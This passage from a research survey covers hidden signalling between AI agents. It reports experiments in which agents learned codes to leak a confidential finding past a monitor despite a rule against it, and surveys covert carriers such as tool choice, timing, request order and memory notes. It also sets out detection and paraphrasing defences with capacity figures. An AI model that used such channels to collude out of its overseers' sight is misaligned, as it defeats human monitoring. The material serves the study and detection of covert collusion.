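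The sentence game is weaker evidence of disobedience because the sender did not know what earned points. It saw its number, its sentence and the score, and a sender that repeated whatever had scored before would end up with a code without trying to disclose anything. The secret still gets out, but an overseer who wants to prevent this would have to look for different signs. Written reasoning may show that a sender knows it is breaking a rule, but it may show nothing of the kind if the sender is only repeating successful choices.

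Earlier versions of the experiment suggest that the instruction can matter. When the researchers told the sender it could let the secret influence its wording, all seven pairs of Sol agents formed a code. In a version with a confidentiality rule, only two of 20 pairs did. The two versions also differed in the report, the monitor and what the sender saw after each round, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. Sol then succeeded in all ten incident games despite a similar rule. How often agents form such codes evidently depends heavily on the details of the task.

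Dineen and colleagues argue that ordinary collaboration has the repeated exchanges, memory and feedback on joint tasks that their agents needed. It does, but seldom in such a simple form. Their agents got an immediate, unambiguous result after every message, and the secret was always one of the same four options. If results came a week later and depended on many other things, agents would take far longer to learn a code.

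Agents have already coordinated without permission outside such experiments, though they did not disguise it. During a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In its August 2026 technical report on the break-in, OpenAI says that agents on separate tasks left each other readable notes in a shared store of software packages, and later in the names of its directories.

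### Clicks, calls and pauses

*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that restricts what agents can do, lists the hidden channels that would remain under its restrictions. An agent could signal by varying the time between its calls to other software, the length of its outputs or whether it makes a call at all. It could also signal through its choice among acceptable summaries, phrasings or orderings.

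The arguments of a call can also carry hidden information. If a search works equally well with 10, 20, 25 or 50 results, an agent can encode two bits in the number it requests. The order of calls can carry more. An agent that has to read ten files, in any order, can choose among 3,628,800 orderings, enough to encode almost 22 bits.

These are upper limits, and some carriers are much less reliable than others. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured this in a study of what websites can learn about an agent's user from the agent's behaviour. A web page offered four references, one of which matched what the agent was looking for, and arranged for each choice to produce a different pattern of requests. The researchers then tried to tell from the pattern which reference the agent had wanted:

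| What the website observes | Most it can carry | Correct, out of four options |
|---|---|---|
| Which link the agent follows | 2 bits for four links | 93.8% |
| Whether it requests a page | 1 bit per page | 89.6% |
| How many requests it makes | 2 bits for four counts | 73.5% |
| The order of its requests | 2.6 bits for three pages | 67.9% |
| How much data it fetches | 2 bits for four sizes | 62.4% |
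| When it makes a request | 2 bits for four delays | 58.6% |

Order has the largest capacity in the table but is among the less reliable carriers, because agents may rearrange their requests or send several at once. Network delays obscure timing. The percentages count only the trials in which the website recorded a signal. It nearly always recorded which link the agent followed, but recorded a usable difference in the amount of data in only 42% of trials.

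The agent in this study reveals something about the user to the website as a side effect of following the link it needs, much as the speed of the machine reveals information to Lampson's second program. A sender and receiver who had agreed on a code could use the same carriers deliberately and add an error-correcting code to make the weaker ones more reliable.

### Marks in the choice of tools

Research on watermarks gives better measurements of how much hidden information an agent's choices can carry and how much this affects its performance. These watermarks are placed in the agent's actions because many platforms show only the actions, and a mark in the wording would often be lost.

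*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the agent's choice of what to do next. At each step, a program prompts the model for possible actions and their probabilities. It then picks an action in a way that encodes part of an identifier, while still choosing each action with its stated probability.

Suppose the model gives three tools, A, B and C, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The program divides these into groups within which every tool is equally likely:

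| Group | Probability of the group | Share for each tool in it | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 0 bits |
| A, B | 20% | 10% | 1 bit |
| A, B, C | 60% | 20% | 1.58 bits |

Each tool's shares add up to its original probability of 50%, 30% or 20%. A random number derived from a secret key selects the group, and the identifier's next bits select the tool within it. Anyone with the key and the same list of probabilities can work out which group the program used and read the bits from the tool it chose. The choice has an entropy of 1.49 bits, and this method can carry up to 1.15 bits on average. A minimum entropy coupling is designed to waste less of the entropy, but this method is simpler to compute.

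Huang and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and ToolBench, where an agent has to choose among software tools. On the standard household tasks, it carried 1.19 bits per step, and the success rate went from 89.5% without the mark to 89.3% with it. A simpler scheme that made half of the actions more likely, like the green moves in chess, reduced success to 78.8% and lengthened the average successful task from 20 steps to 26. On ToolBench, where a step with one clearly right tool leaves little room for a signal, the method carried only 0.49 bits per step, and success went from 59.9% to 59.7%.

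At these rates, a typical household task carries about 25 bits and a typical tool task about 5. A 128-bit identifier would therefore need about five household tasks or 26 tool tasks.

The identifier could be any string of bits, so the same method could carry a message. An agent can also control this channel more easily than the one in its wording, because it chooses which tool to call and can do the calculation above if it can run code.

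The result may not be perfectly hidden, because the method preserves the probabilities that the model states when asked, and these may differ from how often it would actually take each action. Cachin's difficulty of knowing the distribution of innocent covers therefore arises here too. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of obtaining such probabilities from a model. Across steps, the entropies from the two methods had a correlation of only 0.13, so the methods largely disagreed about which steps left the agent a real choice.

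### Marks that survive missing steps and new names

A receiver may not get the whole transcript. Some earlier watermarks depended on step numbers, so one missing step misaligned everything after it. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by putting the watermark in the transitions between actions. A secret key and the actions just before a step determine which next actions the program favours. This resembles the chess watermark, but uses recent actions instead of the board position.

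If the program looks back one step, a missing action spoils at most two of these comparisons. The favoured actions also depend on what came before, so the mark does not systematically make any one tool more common. An overseer who only counted how often the agent used each tool would notice little.

All of these marks fail if somebody renames the tools, because the calculation uses the tools' exact names. Ji and colleagues showed this by testing a version of An and colleagues' method on five models from four companies. With the original names, they detected the mark in every test of 20 combined transcripts. After another model reworded the tools' names and descriptions, detection fell to 5–17%.

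Ji and colleagues' method sorts about 2,100 tools by meaning into 100 groups and puts the mark in the choice of group. A renamed tool usually stays in its group, and the detection rate after renaming was 49% to 66%. The choice among individual tools could carry 1.01 to 1.51 bits per step, depending on the model, but grouping kept only 42% to 50% of that capacity. Grouping also made the mark harder to detect when nothing had been changed, with a detection rate of 71% to 84%. The marked agent made the same choice as the unmarked one in 72% to 83% of steps.

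Their capacity for individual tools is two to three times what Huang and colleagues measured, although both studies used ToolBench. The studies used different models and obtained probabilities in different ways, so figures in bits per step apply to a particular set-up, not to agents in general.

### Messages left in memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, and a sender can use these to reach a receiver that is not yet running. The sender can encode a message in its choice of which notes to change, or hide one in the text of the notes.

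*MemMark* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used the first way to embed a watermark. When an agent learns that a user prefers oat milk, it can reasonably update any of several notes, link the new fact to any of several older ones, and word it in different ways. Zhang and colleagues asked the model for four candidates each time and chose among them with a method that preserves the stated probabilities, as Huang and colleagues did for tools. The average entropy was 1.16 bits for the note to update, 1.14 for the link and 1.26 for the wording. Four equally likely candidates would give 2 bits, so the agents preferred some candidates but still had a real choice.

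The mark hardly changed how well agents answered questions from memory. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score went from 0.282 to 0.280. That average combines two memory systems, one whose score rose from 0.314 to 0.326 and another whose score fell from 0.249 to 0.235. The mark could therefore lower a particular system's score by more than the average drop.

Zhang and colleagues recovered a 40-bit identifier from the final contents of the memory alone. Encoding it takes more than 30 decisions at the measured entropies. But the program stored extra records next to the notes to make the identifier readable, and an overseer who looked at the memory would see them. A hidden message could not use such records, so the receiver would need another way to reconstruct the choices the sender had faced.

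In *StegoMemory*, Mukhopadhyay and Nair (2026) tested the second way. They gave 13 models ordinary requests that involved something worth remembering, such as a user's preferences, and told them to hide a secret string in the answer. Some of the strings were made-up passwords for software services. The researchers supplied seven hiding schemes, including first letters, unusual capitals, choices between synonyms, and foreign characters that look like Latin ones. The agent's memory system processed each answer and stored the result as a note. In a later session, an innocent question retrieved the note, and a decoder for the scheme tried to extract the string.

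Of 14,000 attempts:

- 41.2% produced an answer that contained the string
- 29.8% still contained it after the memory system had stored the answer
- 25.4% yielded at least an approximate version in the later session
- 20.1% yielded the exact string

In 14.4% of all attempts, the exact string got through, the visible task was done properly and another model judged the answer safe. The safety judgment is only limited evidence that the string was hidden, because a monitor that checks for harmful content may not check for odd capitals.

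Mukhopadhyay and Nair call storage the main bottleneck because it removed more than a quarter of the encoded strings, while retrieval removed about 15% of the rest. By their own count, however, more attempts failed before anything reached the memory. Models refused in 21% of cases and made an encoding mistake in another 24%. These figures would leave 56% correct answers instead of 41%, so the first step of the count is uncertain.

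The more capable models tended to refuse more often and make fewer mistakes. Claude Opus 4 refused 42% of the time and made encoding errors 10% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B refused 8% of the time and made errors 41% of the time. Their shares of correct encodings were almost the same, at 48% and 51%.

In these trials, the researchers chose the schemes, told the models to hide something and supplied the decoders, so no agent had to find a code or read one. Mukhopadhyay and Nair also say they did not extract real passwords or attack a memory system in commercial use. An agent that had formed a code through experience, as Sol did, could in principle leave its messages in the same place, but the receiver could read them only if it had kept enough of its own history.

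## Can an overseer tell that a signal is there?

In Dineen and colleagues' security experiment, the monitor read and passed every one of Sol's final updates. Besides reading messages, an overseer can look for a signal by comparing an agent's choices with its normal ones, or by changing the messages and watching what the receiver does.

| Test | What the overseer needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
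| Statistical comparison | A reliable record of the agent's normal behaviour | Signals that leave the frequencies of actions unchanged |
| Reading by a monitor model | The text, and often the key or the receiver's history | Codes in which every message looks ordinary |
| Tests on the receiver | A copy of the receiver, with its memory, to run again | Signals that affect behaviour only later |

### Small biases in long records

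Suppose that an agent normally takes a certain action with probability *p*, and that signalling raises this to *p* + ε. Over *n* actions, the expected surplus is ε*n*. An overseer who knows which action to count can therefore expect a z-score, calculated as for the green moves in chess, of

z = ε*n* / √(*np*(1 − *p*)) = ε√*n* / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

The surplus grows faster than the chance variation, so any fixed bias eventually becomes detectable. If *p* is 50% and the bias is two percentage points, z reaches 4 after 10,000 actions. To stay below a given z, a sender has to halve the bias each time the record quadruples in length.

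This limits the payload too. Suppose the chess player who normally chooses a favourite move 90% of the time uses *m* of *n* moves to send evenly mixed answers, at one bit each. The favourite comes up only half the time in those moves, so the average bias is 0.4*m*/*n* and z is about 1.33*m*/√*n*. To keep z at 2 or less, the player can send at most 15 bits in 100 moves, 150 bits in 10,000 and 1,500 bits in a million, so the payload grows only with the square root of the number of moves.

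*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) gives a simple version of the square-root law of steganography for covers made of *n* independent random bits. If the payload grows faster than √*n*, some detector's error rate approaches zero as *n* grows. If the payload grows more slowly than √*n*, every detector's performance approaches random guessing. Cachin's measure explains the second result. When a small share *m*/*n* of the moves carry the payload, the divergence per move is proportional to (*m*/*n*)², so the total over *n* moves is proportional to *m*²/*n*. This total approaches zero if *m* grows more slowly than √*n*.

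The receiver has to know which moves carry the answers. Ker adds that the law holds only if the secret key grows at least in proportion to the payload. With a much shorter key, an overseer could in principle check every set of positions the key allows.

The law also describes real images fairly well. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested three hiding methods against four detection methods and found close agreement with the law. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) repeated the test with newer methods on two large image sets. The law still appeared to hold, although √*n* log *n* seemed to describe the capacity slightly better.

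A sender can hide more by choosing covers carefully. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) describes senders who run a detector and put most of the payload in images that barely affect its output. When the overseer used the same detector, the safe payload grew roughly as *n*^0.85 for collections of *n* images, up to 16,000. At that rate, 100 times as many images can hide about 50 times as much. The advantage generally shrank when the overseer used a different detector, even an inferior one. An agent could similarly save its signals for situations in which its choices vary most, so an overseer has good reason to keep the details of its test secret.

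### When there is no bias to find

The square-root law doesn't restrict a sender who matches the distribution of normal actions exactly. The bias is then zero, so z stays around zero however long the record is. The safe payload grows in proportion to the number of actions.

*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) attributes the difference between the square-root and proportional results to a disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic. In most work on images, the sender alters an existing photograph. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that a sender who writes the cover can escape the square-root law. A game agent writes its own cover because it chooses every move. With a good coupling, the player with the favourite move could send up to 0.47 bits per move, or almost 470,000 bits in a million moves instead of 1,500.

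Even when a sender leaves a bias in its moves, the overseer needs to know how the agent normally plays to detect it. Suppose the overseer uses 100 innocent moves to estimate how often a new agent plays its favourite move. If the true figure is 90%, the estimate will typically be off by three percentage points. The overseer may be unable to tell a smaller signalling bias from this error, however many later moves it watches.

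A long record can also produce false alarms. If a software update changes the favourite's frequency by two percentage points, z reaches 4 after 3,600 moves, even though the agent isn't signalling. Language-model agents change often because their developers replace the model, rewrite the instructions or assign new tasks. An agent that has been signalling since its first day has no innocent record to compare against. For the maze agents, an overseer could have used the ordinary agent as a comparison.

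### What a monitor model lacks

A monitor model can judge whether a text makes sense and suits the task, so it doesn't need a table of normal frequencies. It can catch a clumsy sentence or a claim that goes beyond the source, but it usually can't decode a message whose meaning depends on something outside the text.

If the monitor lacks the key to a one-time pad, no amount of intelligence will help it. If the code developed through experience, the monitor lacks the earlier messages and what followed them. An overseer can supply these from stored logs, and the monitor could then try to learn the code as the receiver did.

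A text can also contain enough clues for a reader to work out its code. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails while tracking a coin. They then gave its reasoning to models that didn't know the code. The longer these models had to think about the reasoning, the more useful it became to them, and the more often they explicitly worked out what the words meant. This code repeated the same two words alongside a description of each flip, which gave the models far more clues than a monitor would get from a single status update.

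Whether the monitor and the sender come from the same model family may also matter. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters, then asked other models to extract a secret from that reasoning. Monitors based on GPT-4.1 did better than those based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models of the same family may share tendencies that help them decode each other's text, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards hindered it.

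Odd wording, or the lack of it, is weak evidence about whether a signal is there. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a strange passage of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model and say it is unclear whether this was a code or a harmless by-product of training. A monitor that flags everything strange will flag some harmless text, and it can miss a well-made code because such a code can look ordinary.

### Changing the message and watching the receiver

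A hidden signal is useful only if it affects the receiver. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where messages are related to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where messages affect the receiver. It showed that agents can have positive signalling without positive listening.

In their games, two agents saw a table of payoffs that changed every round, exchanged messages and then each chose an action. The messages came to predict the sender's next action, which looked like communication, but changing a message had almost no effect on the other agent's action in 89% of the smallest games and nearly all of the largest. The researchers also repeated the training with every message replaced by a random one before the other agent saw it. The link between message and action was about as strong,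 at 0.198 compared with 0.202 in the smallest games, even though the other agent could learn nothing from the messages it received.

The link arose because the same layers of the network produced both the action and the message, so features that determined one also influenced the other. When the researchers used separate networks, the figure fell to 0.028. An overseer who finds a pattern in an agent's outputs may therefore be seeing a side effect of the agent's design that no receiver uses.

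To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication. For a fixed situation, one supplies each possible message *m* and records the probability of each action *a* by the receiver:

CIC = Σ p(m) p(a|m) log₂ [p(a|m) / p(a)]

The sum runs over all messages and actions, and the result is averaged over many situations. With two equally likely messages, the influence is one bit if the receiver always goes left after one and right after the other, and zero if it ignores the messages.

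An overseer should compare messages within the same situation. Suppose message A makes the receiver go left in half of the games and right in the other half, because the payoffs differ. A count across all games would show no connection between A and either direction, even though the receiver acts on A every time.

Withholding messages is a less reliable test than replacing them. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks often react badly to unfamiliar input, so a blank message may make the receiver fail even if the real messages carried no information. Comparing agents trained with and without a channel can also mislead, because the extra capacity that comes with the channel may help agents learn even if they never communicate, as *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains.

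To test for a hidden signal, the overseer can best replace a message with another real one that has the same open meaning. A receiver that uses only the open meaning should have no reason to act differently. Suppose the receiver chooses among four options and the overseer makes 20 replacements. By chance, the receiver should choose the option that goes with the replacement about five times. If it does so 15 times, z is 5.2. Twenty trials are enough because the overseer controls what the receiver reads, while counting a sender's choices can take thousands of actions. Sol, as receiver, followed the replacement in every test of this kind.

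This approach can even expose a perfectly hidden signal. If the sender and receiver use a one-time pad, a replacement will usually decode to the wrong answer, and the receiver's performance will drop.

The overseer needs a copy of the receiver, including its memory and any key, and a safe place to run it. That may be possible within one company. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* that on a marketplace where agents from competing firms meet, no firm can look inside another's models. The overseer there has only the messages, tool calls and timing, and often not all of those.

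### Comparing the receiver with an outsider

Most messages are supposed to influence the receiver, so influence alone doesn't prove that anything is hidden. The steganographic gap of Anwar and colleagues therefore sets the receiver's gain from a text against that of a sentinel that doesn't know the code. Let X be the task, Y the correct answer and Z the suspicious text, and let U be the best score an agent can achieve with the information listed. Then

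I_rec = U_rec(Y|X, Z) − U_rec(Y|X)

I_sen = U_sen(Y|X, Z) − U_sen(Y|X)

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

The first two lines measure how much the text helps each agent. Dividing the gap by I_rec gives the share of the text's usefulness that only the receiver can access.

In the security experiment, the receiver blocked the malicious connection 98.8% of the time with Sol's updates and 27.5% of the time with a standard sentence, a gain of 71.3 percentage points. A fresh copy of Sol, which can serve as the sentinel, was right 26.2% of the time with the updates, only 1.2 points better than guessing. The receiver's gain was about 70 points larger than the sentinel's, so 98% of the updates' usefulness was private.

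Anwar and colleagues first tested the measure with a simple cipher that shifts letters 13 places. They showed a model its own plain reasoning and gave the sentinel a version with some words in cipher. As the fraction of words in cipher rose from none to all, the private share rose smoothly from 0 to 1. When the sentinel was a smaller model, the gap was negative at first, because the weaker model needed the reasoning more and gained more from it.

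The coin models gave a more realistic test. One model used four code words, two for each side of the coin. Its private share was 0.92 when measured against a sentinel that knew no code words, 0.29 against one that had learned two of the four, and about zero against itself.

In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications. Applicants of one nationality always got a loan and those of another never did, and the model had to convey this without naming the nationality. It learned to write positively about one group and negatively about the other. Using these summaries, the original, untrained model and the trained model both decided 88% of cases correctly. There was no positive gap, so the tone was not steganographic by this definition. Anwar and colleagues note that in the earlier study on which they based this one, longer training led the model from an open cue like this to a private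 code.

They then taught models six arbitrary codes for nationality, such as using capital or lower-case headings, or writing "employment" instead of "job". The receiver made every decision correctly, while a sentinel trained on ordinary summaries was right 48% to 74% of the time. Decisions based on finances alone would be right about 70% of the time. The gap between the receiver and the sentinel was at least 27 points for every code.

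One of these gaps arose partly because the sentinel was unfamiliar with the style of the summaries with coded headings. It scored only 48% on them, but 65% when it first rewrote them in its own style, which cut the gap from 52 points to about 35. An overseer is likely to overestimate the gap in a similar way whenever it fails to get the sentinel to perform as well as it can.

The researchers planted all of these codes or rewarded the models for using them, and they knew which task would reveal them. The gap is harder to use when the overseer has to guess what the message is about. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of test tasks, some payload will produce no gap on any of them. They also describe a signal that is useless until the receiver learns something else. Suppose the secret answer is "yes" or "no", and the receiver will later see a coin toss. The sender uses one hidden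 bit to tell the receiver whether heads means "yes" or "no". The bit reveals nothing about the answer by itself, but the receiver can work out the answer once they see the coin. A test that leaves out the coin therefore shows no gap.

A receiver that suspects a test could also pretend not to understand. But to avoid detection, it would have to do about as badly as the sentinel, and the overseer can keep the sentinel's identity secret or use several sentinels.

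### Partners who know each other well

Ordinary colleagues also understand each other better than outsiders understand them. If one agent writes "same fix as Tuesday", its partner knows what to do but a sentinel doesn't. The gap is then positive even though neither agent tried to hide anything.

Anwar and colleagues accept that the gap can't distinguish deliberate hiding from such differences. In their example, the message is just a noisy measurement of a yes-or-no fact. A receiver that can interpret the measurement is right 69% of the time, while a crude sentinel that always gives the same answer is right half the time. They take this gap as a sign that the sentinel was poorly chosen, and recommend trying several sentinels with different abilities. A gap that persists with very capable sentinels is stronger evidence of steganography.

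This helps with differences in ability but not with differences in knowledge, because even a very capable outsider lacks the partners' shared history. The overseer could give the sentinel that history, but the partners' code may have come from it, as in the security experiment, where the history served as the codebook. In that case, the sentinel might learn the code too and the gap would disappear.

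Choosing a task in which the sender must not reveal a specific fact avoids this objection. Northstar's agent had no legitimate reason to help Harbor identify the malicious connection, so ordinary cooperation doesn't explain updates that do. If they help anyone identify it, whether the receiver or a sentinel with the same history, they are leaking the finding. The objection is much stronger when the task is just to do the job well, because good messages between partners should help with that.

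### One transcript in ten thousand

When few transcripts carry a payload, even an accurate test can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one transcript in 10,000 carries a payload, and that a test flags 90% of those transcripts and 1% of innocent ones. Out of a million transcripts, 100 carry a payload, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones. Only about 0.9% of the alarms are correct, so an investigator would have to examine about 112 flagged transcripts on average to find one real signal.

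For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Ghanem proposes a detector that combines word statistics, timing, tool calls and the relationship between agents' messages and later outcomes. It sets its threshold using control episodes in which nobody colludes, for a false-alarm rate of 1% or 0.1%. At 0.1%, about 8% of the alarms in this example would be correct. To guarantee 0.009% by the same method, the overseer would need about 11,000 control episodes, so it is hard even to establish that a test is this good. The results in Ghanem's paper are placeholders for experiments still to come, so they don't show how well the detector works.

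Using two tests in turn is more practical. Anwar and colleagues suggest screening with statistics that are quick to compute and using their own method only on suspicious cases. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it confirms 81 of the 90 real signals and only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. About 45% of the remaining alarms are correct. But the errors may well not be independent, because two agents that use a lot of shorthand could have unusual word statistics and also be hard for a sentinel to interpret.

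An overseer can also combine evidence from many transcripts by the same agent. If each of 100 transcripts has a z-score of 0.5, none looks suspicious alone, but the combined z-score is 5. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker found that the total safe payload again grows only as the square root of the number of covers, and that in many situations a sender should not spread a message across all of them. Ghanem warns that current methods largely miss messages spread over several sessions. Combining transcripts would help against a sender that signals regularly, but not against an agent that leaks one important bit in a single transcript.

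## Does paraphrasing remove a hidden signal?

An overseer who can't tell which messages carry a hidden signal can have another model paraphrase all of them before the receiver sees them. The overseer doesn't need to know the code, or even suspect that there is one. But paraphrasing preserves the meaning of each message, so it works only against signals that depend on the wording.

### One sentence, two hidden bits

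Suppose an agent reports on a nightly backup by writing, "The backup finished at 3 a.m. and copied 400 files." By prior agreement, "finished" stands for 0 and "completed" for 1. The agent also mentions the number of files to send 1 and leaves it out to send 0. The sentence therefore carries two hidden bits, 0 and 1.

A paraphraser changes it to "After copying 400 files, the backup ended at 3 a.m." The first bit is lost because the receiver finds neither of the agreed words. The second bit survives because the number of files is still there. A paraphraser that left out the number would omit a fact the reader may need.

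Codes based on punctuation or first letters are as fragile as the first bit. Codes based on order or emphasis fall in between. This rewrite put the files before the time, which would have scrambled a code based on their order, but another paraphraser might have kept the order. A paraphraser can't reorder some things, such as the steps of a repair, without changing the meaning.

Information theory makes the limit precise. Let M be the payload, K the meaning of the message and R the rewrite. If the paraphraser chooses its words from the meaning alone, then

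I(M;R) ≤ I(M;K)

because no processing of K can add information about M. If the rewrite also preserves the meaning completely, the receiver can recover K from R, and the two sides are equal. A perfect paraphraser removes everything hidden in the wording and nothing hidden in the content.

Real paraphrasers also reuse some of the original words. Suppose a paraphraser keeps the sender's word 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two agreed words at random. The receiver then misreads 35% of the words, and each word carries about 0.07 bits. With error correction, the sender could still send close to one bit per 15 such words.

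### Three bits per kilobyte

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) measured how much hidden information remains after paraphrasing in practice. They were concerned that models might hide steps of their reasoning in their own text, so they proposed paraphrasing each part of the text before the model continues.

Researchers wrote programs that hid random strings of bits in language models' answers to general requests and maths questions. Most of the answers came from GPT-4. A weaker model, GPT-3.5, rewrote every answer before a decoder tried to recover the string. The programs could use methods that a model of the time was unlikely to work out by itself, so the researchers expected their results to overstate what a model could hide.

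To estimate the capacity, they counted how often the decoder recovered the whole string. If the string has *n* bits and the decoder succeeds with probability *f*, their formula is equivalent to

C = n − H(f) − (1 − f) log₂(2ⁿ − 1)

where H(f) is the entropy of an event with probability *f*. A 30-bit string that the decoder recovers 5% of the time gives about 1.2 bits. The formula treats every failure as a complete loss, so it underestimates a method that often recovers most of a string. Two other ways of estimating the capacity gave similar results.

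After paraphrasing, fewer than 2 hidden bits per answer (about 3 bits per kilobyte of text) remained in nearly all cases. That is a tiny share of what the wording could carry, since one of the models, Llama 2, had an entropy of 783 bits per answer on the general requests. Only the hiding methods that damaged the answers most got more than one bit through.

Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to the general requests. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, and performance fell by 8% on these requests but hardly changed on the maths questions. The maths score reflected how good the written reasoning looked, not whether the final answer was right. At 2023 prices and speeds, having GPT-3.5 rewrite GPT-4's output would have added about 5% to the cost and 50% to the waiting time.

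Some content was hard to paraphrase. If an answer contains an acronym, the paraphraser may not know whether it is real or invented to spell out a payload. Roger and Greenblatt therefore had a model penalise suspicious-looking answers. A hiding program that avoided such answers still got 2 bits through on average. They explain this with a simple estimate, which assumes that the receiver and the paraphraser each spot an *n*-bit message with probability *q*, independently of each other. The receiver then spots the message and the paraphraser misses it with probability *q*(1 − *q*). For a 30-bit message and a *q* of 90%, 2.7 bits get through on average.

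Roger and Greenblatt concluded that hidden reasoning would be mostly useless at 3 bits per kilobyte, but a short secret needs far fewer bits. Northstar's agent had to convey only two bits to identify the malicious connection, which would take about 700 characters at that rate, or six or seven of its one-sentence updates.

### Codes in the format, the wording and the meaning

Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing on the six codes for nationality that they had taught models to use in loan summaries. Two of the codes were in the format, two in the wording and two in the meaning. One paraphraser had instructions to keep every detail and standardise the style. A more aggressive one had instructions to disrupt every possible hiding place, including formatting and sentence structure, while preserving the content. Before rewriting, the receiver made every decision correctly. Afterwards, its accuracy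 depended on the code:

| What carries the nationality | After mild rewriting | After aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Capital or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Which risks the summary discusses | 100% | 95% |
| A favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

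The mild paraphraser erased only one of the six codes. It often rearranged existing phrases, and 27% to 54% of the two-word sequences in its rewrites were new, compared with 68% to 84% for the aggressive paraphraser.

The 38% accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing, so a receiver that learned of the rewriting could reverse all its answers for this code and be right 62% of the time. Low accuracy right after a paraphraser is introduced therefore doesn't prove that the signal is gone.

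The aggressive paraphraser also damaged the summaries. In a sample of 600, a model comparing the originals with the rewrites flagged changed or lost content in 16% of the aggressive rewrites and 3% of the mild ones. One rewrite turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount, and another turned 12 years into "a decade and a half". When a model decided on 2,000 summaries that carried no code, aggressive paraphrasing lowered its overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%. But its accuracy on applications it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%, because vague wording had removed some of the warning signs.

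The steganographic gap helps to distinguish loss of the code from loss of content, because damaged content affects both the sentinel and the receiver. After aggressive rewriting, the gap fell from 52 percentage points to 13 for the headings, but rose from 28 to 30 for the favourable and unfavourable readings.

The researchers planted these codes themselves, and loan summaries leave a lot of freedom in what to emphasise. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that codes that arise during training may be less sharply defined and easier to disrupt. The two codes carried by the summaries' meaning also did not look entirely innocent. One added risks the application never mentioned, so an overseer could have caught it by comparing the summary with the application.

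The results matter for a test that Anthropic has used to look for hidden reasoning. The test trains two copies of the base model that a trained model started from, one on the trained model's written reasoning and the other on paraphrases of it. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the wording may have carried something useful, or the paraphraser may have lost part of the ordinary reasoning, as Anwar and colleagues point out. If the two copies do equally well, there may have been no hidden code, or a code may have survived the paraphrasing.

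### When the agents can adapt

Roger and Greenblatt assumed that a developer would finish training the sender and freeze its weights before training a paraphraser against it. They therefore left out hiding methods designed around the weaknesses of a particular paraphraser.

Mathew and colleagues studied the opposite order, in which the paraphraser is already present during training. They found that hiding strategies can survive paraphrasing when training optimises them against it. This would be expected if the models are rewarded only when the receiver can still read the message after paraphrasing, because training would then favour codes that the paraphraser preserves.

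The paraphrasing tests in *Despite Instructions* show that a sender with frozen weights can adapt too. A separate copy of Sol rewrote Northstar's updates after the monitor passed them. It saw only the public report and the update, and was told to change the wording and sentence structure, preserve the meaning and add no facts. Neither agent knew about the rewriting.

Dineen and colleagues first rewrote the 160 final updates from the ten games in which Sol was the sender. The receiver kept its history of the original wording and had never seen this paraphraser's wording. It identified the malicious connection from 158 of the original updates (98.8%) but from only 72 of the rewrites (45%). The drop was statistically significant in nine of the ten games, but accuracy was still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

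Many of the rewrites changed the facts. In 45 of them, logs were described as under active review when the original update had described them as available or awaiting review. A model-assisted check found only 28 cases in which the original and the rewrite stated the same facts and both stayed within the report. In some of the other 132, the sender had already gone beyond the report, so the paraphraser did not introduce every error.

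In the 28 faithful cases, correct answers fell from 28 to 12. That 43% accuracy is almost the same as for all the rewrites, so factual changes don't explain the drop. Guessing would get at least 12 right only about 3% of the time, which is some evidence that part of the signal survived faithful rewriting.

In the second test, the paraphraser rewrote every update from the first round. The sender remembered its own wording, while the receiver saw and remembered only the rewrites. The researchers played three such games and compared each with a game that had the same sequence of malicious connections but no rewriting. After 20 rounds, all three pairs with rewriting were less accurate than their counterparts. After 60 rounds, they had largely caught up. The table shows correct answers out of 16:

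| Game | No rewriting | Rewriting throughout | Same, with a standard reply | Same, without the receiver's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 14 | 4 | 6 |

The three pairs reached 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%. The last two columns show that the receiver relied on both the rewritten updates and its own history. When the researchers swapped in a rewritten update about a different connection, the receiver usually blocked that connection instead.

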